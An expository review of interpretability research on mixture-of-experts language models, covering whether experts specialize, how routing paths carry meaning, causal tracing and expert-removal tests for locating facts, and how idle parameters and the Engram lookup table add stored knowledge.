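Lasy and colleagues ask what information in the hidden state makes the router choose an expert. A hidden state in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 numbers, but the model seems to distinguish far more features of a text than that. A network can do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, provided that few features are present at once. This arrangement, called superposition, makes single numbers hard to interpret because each one helps represent many features.

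A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns a hidden state x into a much longer list z, of which only a few entries are nonzero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list:

z = TopK(U(x − b) + c)
x̂ = Vz + b

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices U and V and the vectors b and c to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. For gpt-oss-20b, the list has 131,072 entries, of which about 64 or 128 are active for a token. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one feature, such as words for bruises. A language model can label an entry from the passages where it is most active.

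An expert is selected when its logit exceeds a threshold set by the competing experts. Lasy and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each feature pushed an expert over that threshold, then picked the 20 that most distinguished tokens sent to the expert from other tokens. They grouped the features' labels by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters the 20 features fell into.

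If every expert had a single domain, the count would be 1. If the 20 features were a random draw from 50 clusters of equal size, it would average

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The count was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with 1 for a single topic and an estimated 16.6 for a random selection of features. An expert's features are therefore more related than a random selection, but they are far from sharing a single topic. Both reference points are rough. A legal expert might have features for statutes, judges and citations that fall into different clusters, so 1 is a strict standard. If the clusters differ in size, a random selection would occupy fewer than 16.6 of them, so the experts would be closer to random than they appear.

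Lasy and colleagues give two arguments for why experts mix topics, one of which is that mixing reduces interference. Features that share neurons interfere with each other if they often occur together, but cause little interference if they rarely do. A router that sends tokens about both injuries and electronic components to one expert lets that expert hold two separate transformations, and hardly any token needs both. One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b shows this kind of mixing. It responds to "bruised" and related medical words, to code and formulas, to the ends of brand names, and to words such as "diode" and "resistor".

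The other argument is based on load balancing. A small training batch contains few topics, but the balancing penalty still pushes its tokens to spread over all the experts. Tokens on one topic therefore have to go to many experts, and each expert ends up with tokens from many topics. This argument is hard to apply to OLMoE, whose batches of about four million tokens hold some 3,000 documents of average length. It would apply if developers computed the penalty on small pieces of each batch. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite earlier experiments in which balancing on such pieces erased specialization by topic.

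If experts mix topics, a good description should list several. Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe experts from passages grouped by feature, with 45 features per expert. Each group included passages in which the router chose the expert and passages in which the feature was active but the router chose others. The descriptions scored an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, against 0.30 for a lookup table of the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Only 15% of the test passages were positive, so labelling every passage positive would have scored 0.26, only slightly below the lookup table's score on gpt-oss-20b.

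They also ran Herbst and colleagues' method through the same test. It scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of its labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

### Experts that are active in every domain

Other experts have no topic. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each domain they averaged the router's probabilities in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains. In the layers they highlight, a group of two to five such experts, which they call a standing committee, received between 30% and 70.5% of the total probability. These experts tended to handle words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical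 terms were spread over many other experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had standing committees too, even though it has two shared experts for common material.

The measurement overstates how much the model uses these experts, because it takes the router's output at the last token of each question. If all the questions ended with the same cue, such as "Answer:", the routing would agree across domains for that reason alone. In layer 8 of OLMoE, a committee of two experts received 30% of the probability at that position. Two of 64 experts would receive about 3% under an even load, and OLMoE's routing on general web text is fairly balanced, so the committee can't receive such a large share on ordinary text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that committees reflect what the hidden states have in common, perhaps because the test questions share a syntax.

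An expert may appear in the log of a chemistry answer only because it appears in the log of nearly every answer. Comparing that log with logs for unrelated questions in the same format would reveal this.

### Single experts and paths

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree that single experts have many meanings, but look for single meanings in the sequence of experts that a token passes through. They followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in code, before lists and in times such as 09:30 took visibly different paths.

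They explain this by splitting each hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

h = h_visible + h_blind, with W h_blind = 0

The blind part of a hidden state has no effect on which experts run. OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, and its router has one vector for each of 64 experts, so at most 64 dimensions are visible. In the middle layers of six models, the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position were mostly in the blind part. The visible part also changes a great deal from one layer to the next. Each layer therefore sorts tokens roughly and by a different criterion, but the sortings from successive layers can be precise when combined.

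Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by path, meaning the sequence of top-scoring experts across nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. To find out where this structure comes from, they split the hidden states into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't. They clustered each part separately and grouped tokens whose clusters matched in all nine layers. An automated check found at least 95% of the groups interpretable for both parts, but the part that doesn't affect the scores mostly produced groups that repeated one token. Ten tokens sampled from one of its groups included 1.1 different tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for the part that affects the scores.

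This is good evidence that routing captures something more abstract than the word itself, but weaker evidence that a path has only one meaning. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, and dividing tokens more finely makes each group more uniform. Specific paths may also be too rare to label, because in the conventional model discussed earlier, most sampled tokens shared their full path with few or no others.

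### How much of the disagreement is real

The studies apply different definitions of a response, and to different text:

| Study | What counts as a response | Unit | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Largest gate-weighted outputs | One expert | The 40 most extreme snippets |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Share of tokens received | All experts in a layer | Prompts and generated answers |
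| Lasy and colleagues | Any selection by the router | One expert | Ordinary passages |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Router probability at the last token | Small groups of experts | Exam questions |
| Ye and colleagues | Top-scoring expert in each of nine layers | A path | Multilingual web text |

The most visible conflict is over whether one sentence can describe an expert. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for one-sentence descriptions, while Lasy and colleagues report less than 0.4 for the same method. Most of the gap probably comes from the test. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative snippets, extreme examples and a lenient scorer, while Lasy and colleagues used ordinary passages, few positives and a strict scorer. Herbst and colleagues also select examples by output, whereas Lasy and colleagues test routing, but this difference seems to explain little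 of the gap. When Lasy and colleagues selected whole passages by router score instead, and changed the instructions for writing the description, the score on gpt-oss-20b rose only from 0.38 to 0.42. The two results are compatible if an expert's largest outputs follow one pattern but the inputs it is ordinarily selected for follow many.

Two experts can receive similar tokens and still make different contributions to the output. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) found in six models that the regions of hidden states sent to different experts overlap heavily. In three of those models, adding the lower-ranked experts selected for a token still improved the prediction of the next token in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

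An expert's topic is also easy to confuse with the operation it performs. Lasy and colleagues cluster features by the meaning of their labels, so an expert that performs one operation on many subjects would look like a mix of topics. Their example expert responds to "bruis", "haemat" and "rect" (from "rectifiers"), all pieces of longer words. It could partly be completing such words, whatever the subject, although that would not explain its response to code punctuation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routing groups tokens by meaning or by the processing they need.

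Researchers still disagree about whether single experts are coherent enough to serve as the basic unit of interpretation. Lasy and colleagues have the stronger evidence on routing, because descriptions of OLMoE experts with several parts scored about twice as high as single-sentence descriptions on the same model and test. Making experts smaller does not settle the question. Ternovtsii and Bilak built a small model with 8,192 experts that each read one direction of the hidden state and write one. They inspected the words each expert promotes and judged that about 15% of the experts had a single clear meaning and 65% were moderately mixed.

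### What a label allows one to say about an output

Suppose a log shows that the model ran an expert labeled "names of capital cities" just before it wrote "Canberra". The label means only that this expert tended to be active around capital cities in some sample of text. The router may have selected it for another reason this time.

Lasy and colleagues tested each expert's description on 15 passages with tokens sent to that expert and 85 others. For one version of their method on gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64, which corresponds to a description that fits about 64% of the first group and about 13% of the second. Such a description is informative, but roughly a third of the time the expert runs on something the description doesn't cover. Anyone relying on a description should therefore first check that it fits the token in question and that it also holds on text the model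 generated itself.

An expert's label summarizes passages that researchers chose after training, so it does not identify the training text behind an answer. Researchers still need the tests described earlier. Direct logit attribution shows whether the expert pushed toward "Canberra", and removing the expert shows whether the answer depended on it. If the token matches the label and the attribution is positive, it is fair to write that "an expert that is often active on capital cities ran here and directly raised the score of 'Canberra'." Writing that the model took the answer from its "capital cities expert" would claim more than the label can support.

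## Testing whether an expert holds a particular fact

Saying that an expert stores the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia is a much stronger claim than labelling the expert "names of capital cities". Testing the stronger claim requires changing the model.

Researchers usually treat a fact as a subject (Australia), a relation (has as its capital) and an object (Canberra) linked together. If a component stores that link, removing the component should make the model lose this fact and little else. Restoring the component in a run where the model has lost the fact should bring the answer back. Editing the component's parameters should change the model's answer about Australia's capital, however someone words the question, without changing its answer about New Zealand's.

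Each result can also occur when the expert doesn't store the fact. Removing an expert that helps to write any city name would make the model worse at producing "Canberra" and every other city name. A component that only passes on information from earlier layers can restore the answer, and an edit can write a new fact into a place that never held the old one.

### Causal tracing in dense models

The best-known test predates the work on experts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle":

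1. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but reset one hidden state to its clean value, then let the rest of the calculation continue.

The gain from the restored state is its indirect effect:

IE = P(Seattle, one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

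Suppose the probability is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after restoring one state. The indirect effect is 0.33, three eighths of the 0.88 drop caused by the noise.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring what the feed-forward layers added recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject while the model processes its name, and that attention then copies the result to the position where the model uses it.

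A single feed-forward layer contributes too little to trace well, so the procedure restores several neighboring layers at once, and the trace points to a band of layers rather than a single one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does the same in models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right.

Meng and colleagues then tested the idea with an editing method called ROME. It treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a table that turns an input pattern k into an output v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the pattern k\* that stands for the Space Needle, finds an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix so that it returns v\* for k\*:

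Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*, as required. C summarizes the inputs that the layer receives on ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the change along the directions most common in those inputs. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact before the edit.

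In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing with editing on 652 facts that GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at several layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

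When Hase and colleagues tested ROME, it scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

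Their explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Tracing shows where a run carries information about the fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information. An edit at layer 6 can apparently outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. A successful edit is therefore evidence of storage only if the same edit works less well elsewhere.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures what an expert contributes at the last position of the prompt while the routing stays fixed. It uses 256 facts per model, each with one false alternative. The interventions improved the score and rank of the right answer, but in Qwen3 it never ranked first. The paper warns that these effects do not identify where knowledge is stored or how the model would route naturally. Measuring only at the last position could also miss recall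 that happens earlier, while the model processes the subject's name.

### Excluding the experts for a relation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested removing experts on 12 relations, such as countries and their capitals. For each relation, they scored neurons by how much their gate-weighted output raised the log-probability of the right answer. They then ranked the experts by how many of the 100 highest-scoring neurons each contained, and asked the questions again without the top 1, 5 or 10 experts.

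They measured the damage with the mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the right token is the model's most probable continuation, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The mean over n questions is

MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/rankᵢ

For country capitals, the results were:

| Model | All experts | Without top 1 | Without top 5 | Without top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
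| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Mixtral | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The paper's abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, apparently a misreading of the score's fall from 1.0 to 0.76, which is a 24% drop. The discussion also reports that the score stays at 1.0 without the top five experts, but both of the paper's tables list it as 0.76.

Five experts are about 0.5% of OLMoE's 1,024, so a drop of this size suggests that they matter. It does not necessarily mean that the model forgot a quarter of the capitals. The score would be 0.76 if the right city came first for 52% of the countries and second for the rest, or if it came first for 76% and nowhere near the top for the rest.

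The experts do not seem to be specific to capitals either. Expert 56 in OLMoE's layer 13 ranks first for capitals, but it also ranks first for people's birthplaces and fifth for countries' languages. Three of the top five experts for capitals are also in the top five for birthplaces. These shared experts may handle places in general, or help with short factual prompts. The tables don't show what happens to birthplace answers when the capital experts are excluded, or what happens when five random experts are excluded. Either comparison would help distinguish these possibilities.

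Excluding experts sometimes raised the score. On questions that link occupations with ages, Mixtral's score rose from 0.35 to 0.58 without its top ten experts. Qwen1.5-MoE showed a similar rise, but Li and colleagues point out that it was close to guessing on this relation before the exclusion. A change in the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost or gained knowledge.

Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert in each layer, which the exclusions left in place. About 75 of the model's 100 most important neurons were in shared experts. Across all relations, the right answer was among the ten most probable tokens for 3% of the questions when only the shared expert ran in each layer, for none when only the top routed expert ran, and for 82% when both ran, close to the normal 85%. It makes little sense to ask which part stores the facts if neither can produce the answers alone.

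Li and colleagues also suppressed one attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE, which lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Forcing a particular expert in layer 20 to run then raised it to 85% of its original value. If the head stayed suppressed, as their account implies, the expert recovered about half of the loss (from 71% to 85%). They don't report forcing a different expert, so some of the recovery might not be specific to this one.

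### Comparing a sparse model with a dense one

Wang and colleagues, whose *Deconstructing Pre-training* scores neurons in much the same way, compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B on 906 facts from the same 12 relations. They masked the most important components and measured how much less often the right answer appeared among the ten most probable tokens:

| Masked components | Loss in OLMoE | Loss in OLMo-7B |
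|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35% | 96% |
| Top 10 attention heads | 9% | 50% |
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sparsity leads a model to distribute its knowledge instead of concentrating it in a few fragile parts. The difference is large, but the two models differ in much more than sparsity. OLMoE trained on about twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics. It also has half as many layers and uses far fewer parameters per token. They acknowledge that the training mix may be a confound.

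Masking 1% of the neurons is also a different intervention in each model. It masks roughly 10,500 of OLMoE's 1.05 million or so feed-forward neurons, and roughly 3,500 of OLMo-7B's 352,000. But each token uses only an eighth of OLMoE's neurons, so some of the masked ones may not have been used for a given question. This makes it hard to tell which model was disrupted more.

The result for attention heads is easier to interpret. Ten heads are about 4% of OLMoE's 256 but only 1% of OLMo-7B's 1,024, yet OLMoE lost much less. This is evidence that OLMoE is more robust, but not that sparse experts are the reason.

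The masking test covers only relational questions, so a loss of 96% may also mean that the dense model broke down altogether. Checking whether the masked model could still predict ordinary text would show how much of the loss was specific to facts. To isolate the effect of sparsity, a developer would have to train a sparse and a dense model of comparable size on the same tokens.

### Facts that a model knows in only some languages

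Noise and masking put a model into states it would not normally reach. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) instead uses failures that occur naturally. A model may correctly name *Homo habilis* as the species first associated with stone tools when asked in some languages but not in others. Experts that run more in the languages where the model succeeds may help it recall the fact.

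They asked GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B questions in 12 to 42 languages. For each question and language, they averaged each expert's gate weight over all question and answer tokens, then subtracted the expert's usual weight in that language. This kept an expert for Romanian grammar from standing out merely because the model answered correctly in Romanian. They also excluded the first and last few layers and the roughly 5% of experts that had high weights on many different questions.

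A Mann–Whitney test then compared the two groups of languages. It ranks all the values for an expert and checks whether those from the successful languages tend to rank higher. At the 5% significance level, chance alone could flag more than 200 of the roughly 4,600 experts tested in Qwen3, so the researchers also required a minimum difference between the two groups' medians and kept at most 25 experts per question. This left an average of 20 experts in GLM and 17 in Qwen3, about 0.3% of the total.

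Bandarkar and colleagues switched these experts off together, asked the question again and counted how many of the correct answers became wrong:

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number of random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that small groups of experts matter for particular facts. The second row shows that the model does not need the selected experts for every factual question. GLM could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions in any language.

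Neither comparison accounts for how active the experts were on the question. The method selects experts with unusually high weights when the model answers that question correctly, while random experts, or those found for another question, may hardly run on it. Removing more active experts could do more damage regardless of which facts they hold. A fairer comparison would remove experts that are just as active on the question, but no more active in the languages where the model answers correctly than in those where it fails.

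The averages also include the answer's tokens. If a model writes "Homo habilis" only in the successful languages, experts that process this name will have higher weights in those languages, even if they do nothing to connect it with stone tools. Asking another question with the same answer would help distinguish experts that process the name from experts that hold the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the experts might help retrieve the fact without storing it. When they raised these experts' router scores instead, the model did not improve, perhaps because the experts lacked information they needed from earlier layers.

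The method works only for facts that a model knows inconsistently. When the model was right in more than 80% of the languages, switching off the selected experts was much less effective. Most large models probably know the capital of Australia this consistently, so the method may help little with the Canberra answer.

### Forcing tokens onto a chosen path

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) made a model use experts it would not have chosen. They passed Chinese words for religion through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted which expert scored highest for most of the words at each layer. These experts formed the religion path. They then had the model continue 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", while adding 8 to the router logit of the path's expert in each of 16 middle layers.

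The probability of English religion words was 7.1 times as high as under a path of random experts, and 12.4 times as high for a separate list of religion words. Repetition cannot explain the increase, because the Chinese and English words share no tokens. But the probability rose only from about 0.1% to 0.8%, and the text the model wrote barely changed.

Forcing a path had a much greater effect on format. Athmaram and colleagues forced colons in Python code onto the path that colons follow in clock times. Digits then made up 79% of the characters the model wrote next, compared with 9% normally and 2% with a random path. The researchers suggest that the change sustains itself because each digit makes another digit more likely, while a religious word does not have this effect.

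Adding 8 to the logit selects the expert and also raises its gate weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that ranks first naturally. With the weight set to 0.42, religion words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, but at 0.125 the effect disappeared. Experts matched to those on the religion path by how often they run, or by the length of their output, had much weaker effects, so the choice of experts matters as well as their weight.

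These results concern a topic, religion, and a path that makes "gospel" and "blessing" more likely may hold no particular fact about it. The experiment also forced the experts to run at high weight, so it may not show what they do in normal use.

To test normal use, Athmaram and colleagues took cases where the router had selected an expert on the path on its own, removed that expert from one layer, and compared the effect with removing a similar expert from outside the path. Over 64 prompts, removing the path's expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the other expert did. The 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from a fall of 0.62 points to a rise of 0.04, so the test found no reliable selective loss. The equivalent test for clock times had little room to show a difference, because the probability of the right tokens was already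 99.98%.

### What can hide an expert's role

If removing an expert changes nothing, the expert may be irrelevant, but there are several other explanations.

**Redundancy.** Suppose experts X and Y can each supply "Canberra" on their own. As with duplicate retrieved pages, removing only one changes nothing. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, still gives both experts credit, because it averages what an expert adds over every order in which the experts could join the model:

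φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is the set of experts added before expert i, and v is the model's performance with a given set of experts. Adding X supplies the answer in the half of the orders where X comes before Y, and contributes nothing in the other half. X and Y therefore each have a Shapley value of 1/2.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues estimated Shapley values for Mixtral's 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming the capitals of 20 countries. One expert in the first layer was important for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. A researcher who tested only capitals could have mistaken this general-purpose expert for one that stores geographical facts. The first and last layers mattered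 most for capitals. Bandarkar and colleagues leave out such layers, so their method might miss experts of this kind.

Removing an expert usually makes the router pick the next best one. In the four-expert layer from earlier, A and B run with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a researcher removes A, C replaces it and the weights become 0.62 for B and 0.38 for C. Besides removing A, the test has more than doubled B's weight and added an expert that would not have run. C may hide A's role by supplying what A did, or make A look more important than it is by disrupting the answer. The layer's changed output also alters the hidden states, and therefore the choice of experts in later layers.

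When Bandarkar and colleagues switched off experts, GLM corrected 3.9% of its earlier wrong answers, more than the 1–2% they estimate for ordinary variation between runs. They infer that the model sometimes reached the right answer by another route, and that this rerouting probably also hid the importance of some experts whose removal seemed harmless.

Removing a routed expert leaves attention layers and shared experts in place, and they may hold part of the fact. Attention may also have carried the answer forward from an earlier token. If experts retrieve "Canberra" at the position of "Australia" and attention carries it to the last position, removing those experts only at the last position would not prevent the retrieval.

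### Controls for a sound test

Bandarkar and colleagues' swap of experts between questions and Athmaram and colleagues' matching of experts each deal with part of the problem. A convincing test would combine several controls:

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Select the experts with some wordings of the question and test them on others | Experts selected by chance or for one wording |
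| Remove other experts from the same layers that are equally active on the question | General damage from losing busy experts |
| Ask about other capitals, other facts about Australia and other questions with the answer "Canberra" | Experts that serve the relation, the subject or the word |
| Test removal with the router free to choose a replacement, and again with its other choices and weights fixed | Effects of the replacement and the new gate weights |
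| Remove experts in groups, at every token position, and test shared experts too | Backup copies and information that attention has already moved |
| Restore the experts in a run that has lost the fact, and compare with restoring others | Experts that the answer needs but that do not supply the fact |
| Run the same test where the location of a fact is known | A test too weak to find anything |

The last control requires a model in which a known expert handles a known set of facts, and ordinary training may not produce one. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer model can have a separate expert for each relation. In the proof, one attention head encodes the wording of the sentence and another encodes its subject. The router uses the wording to choose the expert, which then looks up the subject.

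But when they trained small models on synthetic sentences about real entities, tokens from each relation spread over several experts, with or without a load-balancing penalty. Relations corresponded to experts only when the researchers added a loss that trained the router to use a specified expert, and this made little difference to accuracy. A model trained this way could be used to check the tests. If a removal test can't find the expert for capitals in that model, its failure to find one in OLMoE is very weak evidence that OLMoE lacks one.

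## Measuring how much knowledge sparse parameters hold

A developer can double the number of experts in a model while each token still uses the same small number of them, so most of the added parameters are inactive for any given token. It is easier to determine whether these parameters add knowledge than to find which expert holds a given fact. Doing so requires only a set of models of different sizes and a way to count what each has learned.

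### More experts, more memorized facts

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models on invented phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries. They recorded the largest book from which each model could recall more than 90% of the numbers exactly. The size of that book depended on the model's total number of parameters, regardless of how few were active for each token. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

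But when the models had to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network, accuracy rose with the number of active parameters, and adding experts helped little. Models trained on ordinary text showed the same pattern. At equal total size, sparse models roughly matched dense ones on trivia but did worse on mathematics and common sense.

Idle parameters can help with recall because the limit on how much a model can memorize depends on all its parameters, whether or not they run. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign yes-or-no labels to n random inputs. A model with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2ᶜᵂ possible settings, so it can't reproduce every labeling unless cW ≥ n. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer sparse model can come close to this limit, because the router can divide the inputs among K experts, each of which memorizes only about n/K of them.

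### Counting knowledge in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model stores. They invented up to 20 million people, drew each person's attributes at random and turned them into short biographies. Because the attributes are random, a model can't predict them from general knowledge.

Picking one option out of S takes log₂ S bits, so a birth city drawn from a list of 200 is worth 7.6 bits. A whole person is worth

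log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

The factors are the numbers of possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. Models are seldom completely certain, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtract the remaining uncertainty:

bits per person = log₂(S₀ / eˡᵒˢˢ)

S₀ is the product in the first formula, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a person's correct values. A model that guesses at random scores 0 bits, and one that is certain of the correct values scores 47.6. For the birth city alone, a model that gives the right city a probability of one half has 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li add the bits for the names, which they compute in a similar way, and divide the total for all people by the number of parameters.

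Allen-Zhu and Li found that dense models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They then replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 experts, so that each token used only 8.8% of the parameters. Capacity per parameter fell by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures and 1.5 with 100, to roughly 1.5 and 0.7 bits. It would have fallen by a factor of about 11 if only the active parameters could store knowledge.

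These figures come from text that contains little besides learnable facts. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20 if seven eighths of the training tokens described other people, who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. Putting a special token in front of each useful biography reduced the drop to a factor of 2.

A total in bits also doesn't show where a model stores its knowledge. After 1,000 exposures, dense models without feed-forward layers stored about as much per parameter as complete ones, so attention layers can hold facts too. Allen-Zhu and Li mention a side experiment in which deleting the last of a model's L layers could remove far more than 1/L of its knowledge, so dividing the total evenly among layers or experts would be wrong.

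### Why recall and reasoning respond differently

Jelassi and colleagues' models used two experts for every token, so the number of active parameters grew only with model width. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) separately varied the number of experts per layer, from 8 to 256, and the number used for each token, from 2 to 16. They trained all the models on the same 125 billion tokens.

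As they added experts, scores on TriviaQA, a trivia test, rose steadily. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, extra experts helped at first and then did harm, even though the training loss kept falling. Two quantities account for most of the difference:

- **Active compute.** Among models with the same training loss, those that ran more experts per token did better at mathematics.
- **Training tokens per parameter.** Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens for each parameter in the whole model, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Trivia scores kept improving as the ratio fell.

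Nakamura and colleagues suggest that when a model has more experts, each one trains on less text, which may be enough to memorize facts but too little to learn a procedure. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and taking the most common of 128 answers each raised the scores, but neither removed the decline. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the best number of experts could be higher with more text.

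The line between recall and reasoning also depends partly on how researchers label their tests. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, as memorization, while Jelassi and colleagues classify it as commonsense reasoning. The result for trivia is more reliable because both studies found that idle experts improve performance on it.

### A table addressed by the text itself

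An expert is an expensive way to store a fixed phrase, because the model has to compute its output each time. In January 2026, researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University proposed moving some of the idle parameters into a lookup table called Engram. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe the steps. Suppose the model has just read "Australia" in "The capital of Australia is":

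1. Engram merges tokens that differ only in capitalization, spacing and the like, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.
2. It takes the last two and the last three tokens, "of Australia" and "capital of Australia". Such short sequences are called n-grams.
3. A hash function, which is a fixed arithmetic rule, turns each n-gram into a row number. Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, and so fetches 16 rows.
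4. It joins the 16 rows into one vector e. Training sets the numbers in the rows, but a finished model returns the same rows whenever the n-grams recur.
5. It compares e with the hidden state h to compute a gate α between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

6. It multiplies W_V e by α, mixes in a little from earlier positions and adds the result to the hidden state.

Here σ is the sigmoid, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the dimension of the hidden state, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The gate can suppress rows that don't fit the context. Cheng and colleagues found high gate values at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". However, they showed only the gates that best matched such patterns, and noted that others had no clear meaning.

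The address depends only on the text, whereas a learned router's choices depend on the hidden state and can change during training. Anyone with the tokenizer and the hash functions can list the rows for a document without running the model, and the list is the same at every stage of training. Because the rows can be known in advance, an operator can also keep the table in a computer's ordinary memory and fetch rows before they are needed. A table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed text generation by less than 3%. Product-Key Memory, a lookup memory design from 2019, instead selects entries by comparing a learned query with stored keys, so its addresses depend on the model's internal state.

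DeepSeek-V4's earliest layers also choose experts by a fixed hash, but those experts still transform the hidden state. An Engram row, by contrast, is a stored vector, and context affects only how the model uses it.

### What the table adds

Cheng and colleagues looked for the best division by moving idle parameters from experts to the table while holding the total number of parameters and the compute per token constant. The loss was lowest with about 20–25% of the idle parameters in the table. In models of about 10 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. Moving about 60% gave roughly the same loss as experts alone, and moving more made the model worse.

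They then trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts per layer, and the other had 55 per layer plus a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

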